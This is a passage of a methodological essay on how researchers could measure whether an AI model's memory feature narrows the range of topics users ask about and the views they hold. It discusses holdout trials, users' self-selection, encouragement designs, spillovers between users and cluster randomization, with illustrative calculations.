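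Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of this asymmetry. People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing these posts. The explanation isn't certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to political content. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other background characteristics, but personality differences could still contribute to it.

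An assistant's memory could have similar lasting effects. If it encouraged a woman's interest in running, she might have joined a club and subscribed to a running magazine, and both would keep prompting her to ask about running after researchers switched memory off. A holdout that only removed memory from existing users could miss the narrowing, which is a good reason to include new users too.

### From exposure to belief

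Across these experiments, larger changes in what people saw did not reliably produce larger changes in what they believed. On Facebook and Instagram, large changes in exposure had no detectable effect on attitudes. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of posts by only about three percentage points, yet views shifted. Other changes to the feed, such as the loss of news posts, may have contributed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an independent study in which a browser extension moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in X's feed. This affected how people felt about the opposing party, although replacing the whole algorithm had not.

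The effect on users' views may therefore depend more on which content changes than on how much of it changes. Tan and colleagues found that memory systems cut the variety of an assistant's answers by about a third, but that figure does not predict how much users' views will narrow. A note that makes the assistant name the same musician every time could have no effect on anyone's politics, while one that slightly alters how it explains immigration could have some.

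Even on X, the shift was in the direction of people's views, not their range. None of these experiments measured how many positions people took seriously, so the evidence that personalization narrows individuals comes from data on what they consumed.

### Why an assistant is different

A home page or feed makes suggestions before the user asks for anything, whereas the user of an assistant starts most exchanges. The Spotify results suggest that this difference should weaken memory's effect, since variety fell by 17.7% for listening that began on the home page but by only 3.3% for listening that began elsewhere. A user who runs can still ask about the Ottoman Empire, and a saved note about her marathon will probably have little influence on the answer.

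But memory also affects the answers to questions that users come up with themselves. The Spotify experiment changed one row on one page. To match an assistant with memory, Spotify would also have had to personalize the results of every search. The row also disappeared after a user's first podcast, whereas an assistant can use the same note about a user in hundreds of conversations.

An assistant also composes its answers, while Spotify's model could only choose among existing podcasts. Two people who pick the same episode about the Ottoman Empire hear the same thing, but if they ask an assistant why the empire declined, they might get different causes, examples and conclusions because its memory records that one is a soldier and the other an economist. Their topic entropy would be identical, so researchers would need the viewpoint tasks in a memory-free probe to detect any narrowing. Composing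 answers could also broaden people, if the assistant used its stored details about the soldier to explain the economics in terms he found interesting.

The purpose of the personalization also matters. Holtz and colleagues stress that the Spotify suggestions were designed only to get people to play more podcasts, and they recommend designing algorithms that also account for variety. A company could build memory to give more useful answers, to keep people chatting for longer, or to introduce them to new subjects, and these versions might affect the range of what people ask quite differently.

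None of these experiments changed what people saw for longer than about three months. Suppose memory lowered a user's topic entropy by 0.01 bits a month, and the standard deviation across users was 0.8 bits. After three months, entropy would have fallen by 0.03 bits, or about 0.04 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 11,000 people per arm to detect the change. After two years, it would have fallen by 0.24 bits, and about 175 people per arm would be enough.

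## What can be learned when users choose the memory setting themselves?

Without running an experiment, a company could use data it already holds, covering far more than three months, to compare people who switched memory off with people who kept it on. But people who change a setting usually differ from people who leave it alone, and some of those differences also affect how many subjects they ask about.

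Privacy concerns can affect both whether people use memory and what they ask. Dash and colleagues found health information in the stored memories of 35% of their participants. Someone who reads such a note and switches memory off may also stop raising private subjects, which would make her log look narrow even with memory off. Someone with one big project might keep memory on to avoid explaining it again, and his log would look narrow because of the project. People also want different things from memory. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up their own chatbots for emotional support, one participant wanted to preserve every memory, while another wanted to block some temporarily.

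People may also turn memory off because of how it affects their conversations. Suppose the assistant mentions the marathon whenever the woman who took up running asks for a recipe, and she gets fed up and turns memory off. Her range of subjects may already have shrunk by then, but she now counts as a narrow user without memory. If many people did the same, memory would look harmless because the users it had narrowed most would be counted in the group without it.

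Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as age, subscription and hours of use. They usually can't check whether the adjustment was enough, because they don't know the true effect.

### A Windows feature with a known effect

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) had a rare chance to compare random assignment with users' own choices. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft turned on a new Windows feature on a random sample of computers and kept it off on the others in the experiment. Outside the experiment, users could turn the feature on themselves, and a few had done so over the previous months. The researchers therefore had a randomized comparison of about 435,000 computers and a voluntary one of about 445,000, with the same measurements for both. They keep what the feature does secret so that they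 can publish the data.

Only 4.5% of computers in the voluntary sample had the feature on. These computers averaged 54 hours of use over two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the rest, and 69% of them fell into the "highly engaged" category, compared with 45% of the rest. Heavy users were more likely to opt in, and they might likewise be more likely to keep an assistant's memory on.

To adjust for such differences, Young and Dillon used each computer's hardware, region and pattern of use to predict how likely its owner was to opt in and what the outcomes would be. They dropped about a third of the computers, mostly ones whose owners were very unlikely to opt in, and compared the rest with similar ones. The table shows the results for a general measure of performance and for the outcome Microsoft designed the feature to change.

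| | True effect, from the experiment | Voluntary comparison, unadjusted | Voluntary comparison, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General performance | +0.21 | +1.21 | +0.21 |
| Probability of the targeted outcome | −43% | −54% | −54% |

The adjustment worked almost perfectly for general performance, but only with careful modelling. One common machine-learning method, left on its default settings, gave an estimate of −55 instead of +0.21, with an even larger margin of error.

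For the targeted outcome, the adjustment made almost no difference, and the best estimate was still about a quarter too large. Young and Dillon suspect that an unmeasured factor influenced both the decision to opt in and the outcome. Among computers with the feature on, the measured characteristics predicted this outcome barely better than chance.

A standard check did not reveal the error. Researchers often calculate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain away an estimate entirely. For the targeted outcome, where the estimate was wrong, it would have had to account for about 75% of the unexplained variation in both opting in and the outcome, which seems very reassuring. For general performance, where the estimate was right, 1.3% would have been enough. The check tests only whether the true effect could be zero, so a large estimate passes easily even when its size is wrong.

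The effect on general performance was only about 0.03 standard deviations. Memory's effect on topic range could well be that small. If so, an estimate based on users' own choices would look fragile even if it were correct.

Adjustment might also work less well for memory. A company knows a user's subscription and hours of use, but probably not whether she worries about privacy or is tired of the assistant mentioning her marathon. Unlike Young and Dillon, who had no record of the outcomes before people opted in, the company could match each person who switched memory off with someone who kept it on and had the same topic entropy over the previous six months. That would remove stable differences between them, but not the effect of something that happened in the month one of them changed the setting, such as starting a new job.

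The voluntary data were better at showing which computers the feature affected most. Young and Dillon grouped computers by hardware, manufacturer and use, and the groups ranked in the same order as in the experiment, although the estimated effect was too large in every group. A company could likewise use voluntary data to find the kinds of users whose questions and thinking seem to narrow most, and enrol more of them in a randomized holdout.

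### Switching memory off inside a holdout

Users also make choices within a holdout, since a company can withhold memory from one group but people in the other can still switch it off. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends separately reporting the assignment effect (intention-to-treat effect) and the complier effect (local average treatment effect) in such cases. The complier effect is the average effect on people whose setting the assignment changed. In a holdout, these are the people who keep memory on if they get it.

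Suppose 20% of the memory group switch memory off. The entropies in this table are invented.

| | Share of people | Entropy if assigned memory (bits) | Entropy if assigned no memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep memory on | 80% | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Would switch it off | 20% | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| Everyone | 100% | 2.96 | 3.00 |

The assignment effect is 2.96 − 3.00 = −0.04 bits. It comes entirely from the 80% who keep memory on, so the effect on them must be

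−0.04 / 0.8 = −0.05 bits

which matches the first row. Researchers can't read the answer off that row directly, because nobody in the group without memory has a setting to switch off. They see only that group's average of 3.00.

Two shortcuts overstate the effect of memory. If researchers compare people in the memory group who kept memory on with those who switched it off, they get 2.85 − 3.40 = −0.55, eleven times the true effect. If they compare the people who kept it on with everyone in the group without memory, they get −0.15, three times the true effect. Both estimates are biased because the people who switch memory off in this example have unusually broad interests, so excluding them lowers the average for those who kept it on, whether or not memory has any effect.

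A regulator who wants to know how offering memory with an off switch affected users needs the assignment effect. The complier effect is more useful to someone deciding whether to leave memory on, although it is an average and the effect on that person may differ.

Dividing by 0.8 makes the estimate larger but no more certain, because the margin of error grows by the same proportion. A trial also needs more people when some of them switch memory off. If entropy has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, detecting an effect of 0.05 bits takes about 4,000 people per group when everyone keeps memory on, and about 6,300 when 20% switch it off.

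The division is valid only if nobody in the other group has memory and the assignment has no effect on people who switch memory off. The second condition is doubtful, because people may use memory for a while before switching it off. Suppose the 20% keep it for three months and narrow by a lasting 0.02 bits. They then contribute 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 bits of the 0.04-bit difference. The other 0.036 bits come from the people who kept memory on, so the effect on them is 0.036 / 0.8 = 0.045 bits instead of 0.05. Researchers should therefore record when people switch memory off, since someone who does so in the first week is unlikely to have narrowed much because of it.

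Researchers who run their own chatbot, as Akbulut and colleagues did, largely avoid these problems, but outsiders who want to study how people normally use ChatGPT can't avoid them.

### Encouraging people to change the setting

Outsiders can still ask people to change the setting, pay them to do it or help them find it. In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose who gets this encouragement, and each person then decides whether to change the setting.

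*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* shows that researchers can help users turn memory on, although everyone in the study got the same help. The survey used screenshots to guide ChatGPT users through the settings menu and asked them to make sure that memory was on. Participants then typed "What is my name?" to check whether ChatGPT had information about them. The researchers paid $12 an hour, and 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini completed the study.

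Another 806 people started the survey and gave up, some because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account and others because the chatbot was slow. Participants were also supposed to start a new chat for every question, but four of the 32 usable chat links the researchers checked contained earlier conversation. That was in a single session, and people are likely to drift further from their instructions over six months.

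In a longer study, researchers would have to check settings repeatedly. Asking ChatGPT for the person's name is a weak test of whether memory is on, because ChatGPT can sometimes take the name from the account. Participants could instead mention an odd, harmless fact in one chat, such as the name of an invented parrot, and ask for it in a new chat a week later. Researchers should also take everyone through the settings menu before randomizing them, so that those who find it too much trouble drop out before they are assigned to a group.

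Suppose researchers randomly encourage half the participants to use memory. Six months later, 80% of the encouraged people have memory on, compared with 60% of the others, and the average entropy of the encouraged group is 0.01 bits lower. The complier effect is the difference in entropy divided by the difference in memory use:

−0.01 / (0.80 − 0.60) = −0.05 bits

The logic is the same as in the holdout. About 60% of people would have memory on with or without encouragement, and 20% would have it off either way. The whole difference of 0.01 bits must therefore come from the remaining 20%, the compliers, whose setting depends on the encouragement.

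This estimate therefore applies only to people whom the nudge could sway. The study can't show how memory affects the 60% who would have had it anyway, a group that may include the heaviest users, whose assistants have stored the most about them. Different nudges also sway different people. A payment of $20 might persuade those who don't care about the setting, while technical help would reach people who wanted to change it but couldn't find the menu. Two well-run studies could get different complier effects for this reason alone.

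Encouragement also requires a very large sample. Detecting a difference of 0.01 bits between the groups (d = 0.0125) takes about 100,000 people per group. A holdout in which everyone kept the assigned setting would require 4,000 per group to detect the same complier effect. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the share of people whose setting the nudge changes, so a nudge that changes the setting of one person in five requires 25 times as many people as the holdout. If it changed the setting of three in five, the study would require about 11,000 per group. A university team with 1,600 people per group and the weaker nudge could detect a complier effect of 0.4 bits, half a standard deviation, but not much less.

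Where memory is on by default, paying people to switch it off may change use more than encouraging people to switch it on, because most already have it on. Employers might have even more influence. According to OpenAI, administrators of some regulated ChatGPT workspaces can make the improved version of memory, which is off by default, available to selected roles. A hospital or bank could randomly choose which staff get permission. Some staff with permission would not use it, but nobody without permission could, so the difference in use might be large. The results would apply to the range of things people ask at work, which their jobs already limit.

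### When encouragement misleads

A weak nudge makes the estimate of the complier effect unreliable. Suppose a reminder raises memory use by only two percentage points, from 60% to 62%. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so the measured change could easily be half a point, five points or slightly negative. Dividing the difference in outcomes by half a point instead of the true two points makes the estimated effect four times as large, and dividing by a negative number reverses its sign. By a common rule of thumb, the change in use should be at least three times its standard error, or about seven points in a study of this size. Researchers can test several reminders in a small pilot and keep the one that leads the most people to change their setting.

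Some people may do the opposite of what the nudge asks. Statisticians call them defiers. A friendly message about the benefits of memory might remind someone that the assistant is keeping notes on her, and she might switch it off. Suppose encouragement leads 25% of people to turn memory on and 5% to turn it off. Memory narrows the first group by 0.05 bits and the second by 0.30, perhaps because people with one intense interest are the first to resent hearing about it. The encouraged group then differs from the other by

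(0.25 × −0.05) + (0.05 × 0.30) = +0.0025 bits

Dividing by the 20-point net change in use gives +0.0125 bits. This estimate suggests that memory has a broadening effect, even though it narrows everyone whose setting changed.

Researchers can look for defiers by recording everyone's setting on the day before the message. Among people who already had memory on, if those in the encouraged group switch it off more often than those in the other group, the message is probably the reason. Encouraging only people who have memory off would be safer, since they have nothing to switch off.

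The hardest problem is that a nudge may affect what people ask even if it doesn't change their memory setting. People who are reminded that the assistant remembers past chats also learn that the assistant builds a profile of them. They might stop asking about their health, which would narrow their prompts, or try to seem more interesting. Suppose these reactions lower the encouraged group's entropy by 0.005 bits on average. If the nudge changes memory use by 20 percentage points, we divide by 0.2 and get an error of 0.025 bits, half the true effect in the example. If it changes use by two points, the error is 0.25 bits, five times the true effect.

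The best remedy is to give both groups almost the same experience. Everyone could read the same explanation of memory, open the same menu and receive the same payment, and a coin toss could decide whether researchers ask each person to leave memory on or off. Both groups would then know equally well that the assistant can keep notes. Researchers could also send the message to people who cannot change their setting, such as employees whose company has disabled memory. If those people start asking about fewer subjects than similar employees who got no message, the message itself must be the cause.

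### A consent prompt and a year-end summary

Companies also nudge people towards memory through ordinary product decisions, but they seldom choose at random whom to nudge. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer-term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that in most of the world, OpenAI automatically enabled a light version of chat-history memory for free users who already had memory on. In the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, users saw a prompt before activating it. People tend to keep the default, so a smaller share of European users probably ended up with the feature.

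OpenAI's launch resembles an encouragement design, but the version people saw depended on their country rather than on random assignment. Europeans and Americans ask about different things for many reasons besides memory. Suppose memory use was 50% in Europe and 90% elsewhere, and that users outside Europe already had 0.04 bits less entropy before the launch. Dividing that −0.04-bit difference by the 40-point difference in use gives an apparent complier effect of −0.10 bits, even if memory had no effect. Comparing Europeans who accepted the prompt with those who declined it avoids the differences between countries but brings back self-selection. OpenAI could have solved both problems by showing the prompt to randomly chosen Europeans a few months before the rest.

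Old choices can also carry over to new features. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI launched a more powerful, chat-history version of memory for paying users in April 2025, it automatically excluded people who had already opted out of memory. The group without the new version therefore included people who had rejected a simpler feature months earlier and may never have considered the new one. Comparing this group with everyone else would partly measure how people who were wary of memory in 2024 differ from people who weren't.

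OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* describes another nudge, an optional summary of how a person used the assistant in 2025. To get it, users needed a minimum amount of activity and had to have both saved memories and chat-history memory turned on. OpenAI offered it to consumers on certain plans in six countries. People could switch memory on just to qualify, and some of them probably forgot to switch it off again.

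These people are not a random sample of users. They had used ChatGPT enough to qualify, and they were curious enough about themselves to give up some privacy to get a summary. They also changed the setting around New Year, when many people take up new interests anyway, so if their prompts became more varied in January, memory might not be the cause.

The activity threshold offers a better comparison. People who just reached it should be much like people who just missed it, so any jump in memory use at the threshold would be almost as good as random. OpenAI could compare the later topic entropy of the two groups, as long as it did not use the same threshold for anything else. The jump may be tiny, though, because most people near the threshold would already have had memory on or would never have heard of the summary.

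Even then, the summary could influence people directly, because it shows them the main themes of their conversations. A woman who learns that she spent most of the year asking about running may decide to ask about something else, or come to think of herself as a runner. Both reactions could happen even if the assistant remembered nothing in February. If OpenAI repeated the offer, it could separate the effect of the summary from the effect of memory by giving everyone the summary and then sending a randomly chosen group a message suggesting that they switch memory off.

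### Partial use

These calculations treat memory as either on or off, but many people use only part of it. OpenAI explains that in ChatGPT's older settings, users can allow saved memories but not chat-history memory. Turning off saved memories turns off both. Users can also write custom instructions, which are standing directions for ChatGPT. Someone with memory off might write "I'm a vegetarian and I run marathons" there and get many of the same tailored answers.

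Temporary chats never create or update memories, but they can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. A researcher who counted them all as memory-free would misclassify some. Temporary chats can also skew the assistant's memory of a user. If the woman asks about her health and her divorce only in temporary chats and about running in ordinary ones, the memory will overstate how much of her life running takes up.

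Deleting a saved memory doesn't always remove the information. A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, and if the user deletes the memory but keeps the chat, the same fact may return through chat-history memory. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. If someone switches memory off from March to May and on again in June, the assistant could therefore draw on what that person wrote in April. Researchers who pay people to switch memory off for a few months can't assume that the assistant will have no information about them when they switch it back on.

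The number of stored notes also varies widely among people with memory on. Dash and colleagues found entries for 65 of their 80 participants, an average of about 32 each. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a study of donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found 7,051 memory updates from 766 of 1,057 users, or about nine each. Much of this gap may reflect how much people used ChatGPT, because Dash and colleagues recruited only people with at least 100 conversations. Comparing people who have many notes with people who have few would therefore again risk confusing the effects of memory with those of heavy use. A lack of notes also doesn't prove that memory was off. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* suggests that some of the other 291 users may have disabled it, but others may never have written anything that ChatGPT stored.

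Partial use complicates the complier effect too. Suppose encouragement raises the share of conversations with memory from 60% to 80%. Researchers can still divide the assignment effect by 0.2, but they would divide by the same number whether a fifth of people switched memory on for everything or everyone used it for an additional fifth of their conversations. If narrowing develops only after months of uninterrupted memory, the first change could narrow some people a lot while the second narrows nobody. The assignment effect avoids this problem because researchers don't have to define how much memory use counts as having memory.

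Many users may not know that the notes exist, because ChatGPT writes nearly all of them unasked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* put the share at about 95% by searching the user's preceding message for commands such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors. Only 25 of the 80 participants studied by Dash and colleagues had ever asked ChatGPT to remember something.

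Users may still know about notes that ChatGPT saves automatically, since OpenAI states that ChatGPT tells them when it saves or updates a saved memory. However, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that the notice did not appear every time in its own tests. These findings concern the older list of saved memories. According to the paper, the histories that users can export no longer seem to include individual memory entries, so outsiders would have more trouble repeating the count today.

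Someone who has never heard of the memory feature has not chosen to keep it on, even though her setting is the same as that of someone who reads the notes it saves every week. She may also react differently to a reminder about the setting, because it would be how she first learned of the notes. Researchers could ask everyone at the start what they think the assistant remembers about them, along with several unrelated questions about the app so that memory doesn't stand out. They could then estimate the reminder's effect separately for people who already knew about memory and those who didn't.

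## Can users without memory still be affected by it?

A memory holdout measures the effect of giving everyone memory only if each person's questions and views are unaffected by other people's memory settings. Statisticians call this condition no interference. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, point out that it fails for infectious diseases, where vaccinating one person can also protect her neighbours. Memory may also have spillovers, meaning that some users' memory may affect people who don't have it.

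### Housemates, colleagues and readers

A shared account is the simplest case. Suppose the woman who took up running is in the memory group, and her husband is in the holdout group but sometimes uses her account on the family tablet. When he asks about holidays, the assistant may suggest a city with a marathon. It may also store a note about his holiday that later changes the answers she gets.

People also pass answers on. If a user with memory asks for team outing ideas and forwards the resulting list of riverside paths to a colleague whose assistant has no memory, he may start asking his own assistant about riverside paths. He probably won't know that memory shaped the list. ChatGPT can show users some of the past chats or notes behind an answer, but OpenAI says that shared links leave these out. Colleagues can also write together in Pages, the shared documents that OpenAI added to ChatGPT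 in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), sharing a Page doesn't give anyone access to a colleague's private chats or memory, but everyone who can view the Page sees what that colleague added to it.

Published text reaches even more people. A user whose assistant has no memory may read a blog post or petition that someone else wrote with a memory-enabled assistant, and the user's own assistant may find the same text when it searches the web.

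Nobody seems to have measured spillovers from memory, but two trials of other AI tools looked for something similar. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only some patients had access to a chatbot. The researchers tested whether seeing patients who had prepared with it changed how doctors treated patients without access, and found no sign that it did. This is only mildly reassuring, because a consultation is short and mostly about one person's health, while colleagues talk about many subjects for years.

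Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half were randomly given Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email, which they could change on their own, but not their time in meetings, which they would have had to change together. The results were much the same for workers with more close colleagues who had Copilot. But the median worker had only one such colleague, so the trial could hardly have detected a spillover that appears when most of a team has the tool.

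### How wrong would the result be?

Suppose topic entropy would average 3.00 bits if nobody had memory and 2.90 bits if everyone did, so launching memory changes it by −0.10 bits. A company gives memory to everyone except a small holdout group. If the holdout group still experiences 30% of the effect through the people around them, their average falls to 2.97 bits, and researchers would report an effect of −0.07 bits. If other people's memory instead broadens the holdout group's range of topics, researchers would overstate how much memory narrows it.

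| Effect of other people's memory on the holdout group | Memory group (bits) | Holdout group (bits) | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.90 | 3.00 | −0.10 |
| Narrows it by 0.03 | 2.90 | 2.97 | −0.07 |
| Broadens it by 0.03 | 2.90 | 3.03 | −0.13 |

Users without memory could plausibly end up asking about a wider range of topics. If their friends have each become absorbed in a different hobby, they will hear about running, birdwatching and baking bread, and may ask about all three.

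Colleagues might also divide their work according to whose assistant has memory. If the runner's assistant has stored the details of the annual budget, her team may send her every question about it. Her colleagues' logs would lose a frequent topic and look more varied, while hers would look narrower, even though nobody's interests had changed.

Enrolling more people doesn't remove any of these biases. It only makes researchers more certain of the wrong number.

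### Finding memory somewhere else

People in a holdout group can also replace the missing memory themselves, which is substitution rather than spillover. A man whose ChatGPT has no memory might use another company's assistant with memory, open a second ChatGPT account, describe himself in his custom instructions, or paste a summary of himself into each new chat.

If a company randomizes accounts instead of people, one person can end up in both groups. Each ChatGPT account keeps its own chats and memory, so a user could have memory on her personal account and none on her work account. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced account switching for ChatGPT's phone apps, which makes second accounts easier to use. The feature also works on the web. According to OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile*, people can stay signed in to two accounts at a time, own more than two, and create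 another for free. If the user later merges her personal account into a company's ChatGPT Business workspace, her memories merge as well, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*.

Using two accounts can also make a person's interests look narrower than they are. If a woman asks half her questions about spreadsheets and half about running, her topics have an entropy of 1 bit. If she moves the running questions to a second account, each account has an entropy of 0. Memory gives her a reason to do this, since separate accounts stop the assistant from bringing up running when she asks about spreadsheets. Measuring entropy by account would then make memory appear to narrow what people ask about, even though they still ask about the same things.

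Claude and Gemini can now import memories from rival assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for getting the old assistant to list everything it has stored about the user, who then pastes the reply into Claude. Free users can do this too. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, so a detail such as a running habit might not transfer. Google announced a similar feature for Gemini in *Make the switch* (2026), and The Decoder describes it as borrowed from Anthropic.

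Gemini can also import a person's full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude, in files of up to 5 GB. The import feature excludes work and school accounts, and in April 2026 it also excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). Substitution might therefore be more common in some regions than in others.

OpenAI lists past chats, files and connected apps among the possible sources of ChatGPT's memory, but not imports from rival assistants. Users can still move material by hand. A reply to brad_wang's *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum suggests exporting conversations from one account and uploading the file to a new chat in another.

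Researchers can partly correct for substitution. Suppose 30% of the holdout group use another assistant whose memory narrows them just as much as ChatGPT's would. The group averages 2.97 bits, and the assignment effect is −0.07, the same as in the spillover example. But memory use now differs between the groups by only 70 percentage points, so the complier effect is

−0.07 / 0.7 = −0.10 bits

This correction doesn't work for spillovers. If everyone in the holdout group goes without memory, the difference in use is 100 percentage points, so the correction divides by 1 and leaves the estimate at −0.07. The correction may not be necessary for substitution either, since a company that wants to know how its own feature affects people who can get memory elsewhere should use the uncorrected −0.07.

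To make the correction, researchers have to know which AI tools each participant used. Dillon and colleagues could tell from Microsoft's records that some workers in the group without Copilot had obtained a licence anyway, but their data did not cover other AI tools such as ChatGPT. In a memory holdout, researchers could ask participants every month which assistants they had used and whether each one seemed to remember them. The analysis should still include people who used a rival assistant, since losing memory may have driven them to it.

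Substitution can also distort the log. Suppose a woman in the holdout group asks 60% of her questions about running and 10% about each of four other topics, which gives an entropy of 1.77 bits. If she takes half of her running questions to Claude because its memory includes her training plan, the entropy of her remaining ChatGPT log rises to 2.13 bits. Her interests are no broader, but the higher entropy in the holdout group exaggerates memory's narrowing effect. A memory-free probe avoids this error because it covers her interests no matter which assistant she uses.

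### Randomizing households and workplaces

If most spillovers stay within households or workplaces, researchers can randomize whole households or workplaces, so that either everyone in one has memory or no one does. The runner and her husband would then be in the same group. This design needs more participants because people who live or work together tend to ask about similar things, so a second person from the same office adds less information than a stranger would.

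The number of people needed grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of participants in each household or workplace. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between households or workplaces. It is 0 if people in the same office are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. The table uses guessed values of ρ and starts from the 1,570 people per arm needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations when researchers randomize individuals.

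| Unit that researchers randomize | m | ρ | Design effect | People per arm | Units per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | – | 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| Household | 2 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1,880 | 940 |
| Workplace | 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 5,420 | 109 |
| Town | 10,000 | 0.01 | 101 | 159,000 | 16 |

Randomizing by household loses little statistical precision, but a company has to work out who lives together, perhaps from shared devices or payment cards, and it will make mistakes. Randomizing by workplace loses much more precision, and choosing bigger workplaces hardly helps. With ρ = 0.05, 50 people in one office provide as much information as about 14 unrelated people, and 1,000 people in one office provide as much as about 20.

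The true ρ for workplaces could be higher. In the Copilot trial, a worker's firm alone explained 25.6% of the variation in how often people used the tool. That figure is for frequency of use, not range of topics. If ρ were that high for topic entropy, the design effect for offices of 50 would be 13.5, and each arm would need about 21,000 people. Adjusting for a baseline month would lower these numbers because it removes lasting differences between offices.

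Randomizing workplaces also doesn't prevent spillovers between them. In the earlier example, 0.03 of the 0.10 bits comes from other people's memory. If two thirds of that influence comes from colleagues and the rest from friends elsewhere, a trial that randomized workplaces would estimate an effect of −0.09 bits, which includes the colleagues' share but not the friends'.

### Varying how many people have memory

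Researchers can measure a spillover directly by varying how many people around a user have memory. In a two-stage design, they first randomly choose what share of people in each workplace will get memory, then randomly choose which people. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, randomly assigned each village a share of households to treat, then randomly chose the households. This let the researchers look for effects on untreated households in treated villages.

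The table applies this to memory. Suppose that having an assistant with memory lowers a user's entropy by 0.07 bits, and that her colleagues' use of memory lowers it by up to 0.03 bits, in proportion to the share of them who have it.

| | Workplaces where 20% have memory (bits) | Workplaces where 80% have memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| People with memory | 2.924 | 2.906 |
| People without memory | 2.994 | 2.976 |
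| Everyone | 2.980 | 2.920 |

Hudgens and Halloran defined four effects that researchers can read from such a table. The direct effect compares people with and without memory in the same kind of workplace, and is −0.07 in both columns. The indirect effect compares people without memory across the two columns, and is −0.018. The total effect compares someone without memory in a 20% workplace with someone with memory in an 80% workplace, and is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, −0.088. The overall effect compares the average for everyone in each column, and is −0.060.

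A simple holdout would measure only the direct effect. In the two-stage design, raising the share of people with memory by 60 percentage points lowers entropy by 0.018 bits among those without it, so raising the share from 0 to 100% should lower entropy by 0.03 bits. This assumes the effect is linear, which might be wrong if a topic spreads only once most of an office is talking about it. Including some workplaces where nobody has memory would make the estimate depend less on this assumption.

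The design also requires spillovers to stay within workplaces, a condition that *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference. If entropy has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, detecting a spillover of 0.018 bits takes about 31,000 people without memory in each kind of workplace, even before allowing for the design effect. In workplaces where 80% of people have memory, the study would need about 155,000 people in total to include that many without it. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* observes that two-stage trials are rarely conducted or justified, which may be because they need such large samples.

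An ordinary holdout can provide an easier check, by comparing people in the holdout group who share a household with exactly one other user. If the company randomized individuals, chance decided which housemates got memory. Any systematic difference between those whose housemate has memory and those whose housemate doesn't is therefore a spillover.

Researchers could instead exclude people in the holdout group who have links to memory users, but this can create bias. If half of all users have memory, a person with one linked account has a 50% chance of staying in the analysis, and a person with five has a 3% chance. The holdout group would then consist mostly of people who share little with others, while the memory group would still include people who share a lot. To avoid this, researchers should use links from before the trial and apply the same exclusion rule to both groups, for example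 by dropping everyone with a linked account. The result then applies only to people without such links.

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret exclusions. The study compared the productivity of researchers who appeared to write with AI and those who did not. After dropping comparison authors who already had links to future AI users, it estimated productivity gains of about 20% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 81% in 2025. Dropping those with such links at any point in the study raised the estimates to 25%, 51% and 88%. Spillovers might explain the increase, because the stricter rule would have removed some authors who benefited from them. But productive authors may also form more links, and removing them from the comparison group would raise the estimates too. The paper notes that the exercise does not limit how large a spillover could be.

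### When everyone uses the same model

Companies train new models partly on users' conversations, so memory could eventually change the answers that everyone gets. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it does not train on content from its business and education workspaces, but people in those workspaces still use a model trained partly on other people's chats. Google also trains its models on imported chats, so conversations shaped by ChatGPT's memory could influence Gemini.

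No holdout that randomizes users can detect an effect that reaches everyone through the model. Suppose memory lowers a user's entropy by 0.10 bits directly, and training on conversations shaped by memory lowers everybody's entropy by a further s. Starting from 3.00 bits, the difference between the groups is

(3.00 − 0.10 − s) − (3.00 − s) = −0.10

whatever the value of s. If s is 0.05, launching memory narrows people by 0.15 bits, and a trial with a billion users would still report 0.10. Randomizing households, workplaces or countries has the same limit, as long as everyone uses the same model.

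Recommender systems provide some evidence that shared training can affect a comparison group. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analyzed a test in which a large platform recommended newer content in randomly chosen countries. Consumption of newer content also rose in the other countries, especially where people's tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. Users in the treated countries probably produced data about new content, which trained the recommendations for everyone. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous.

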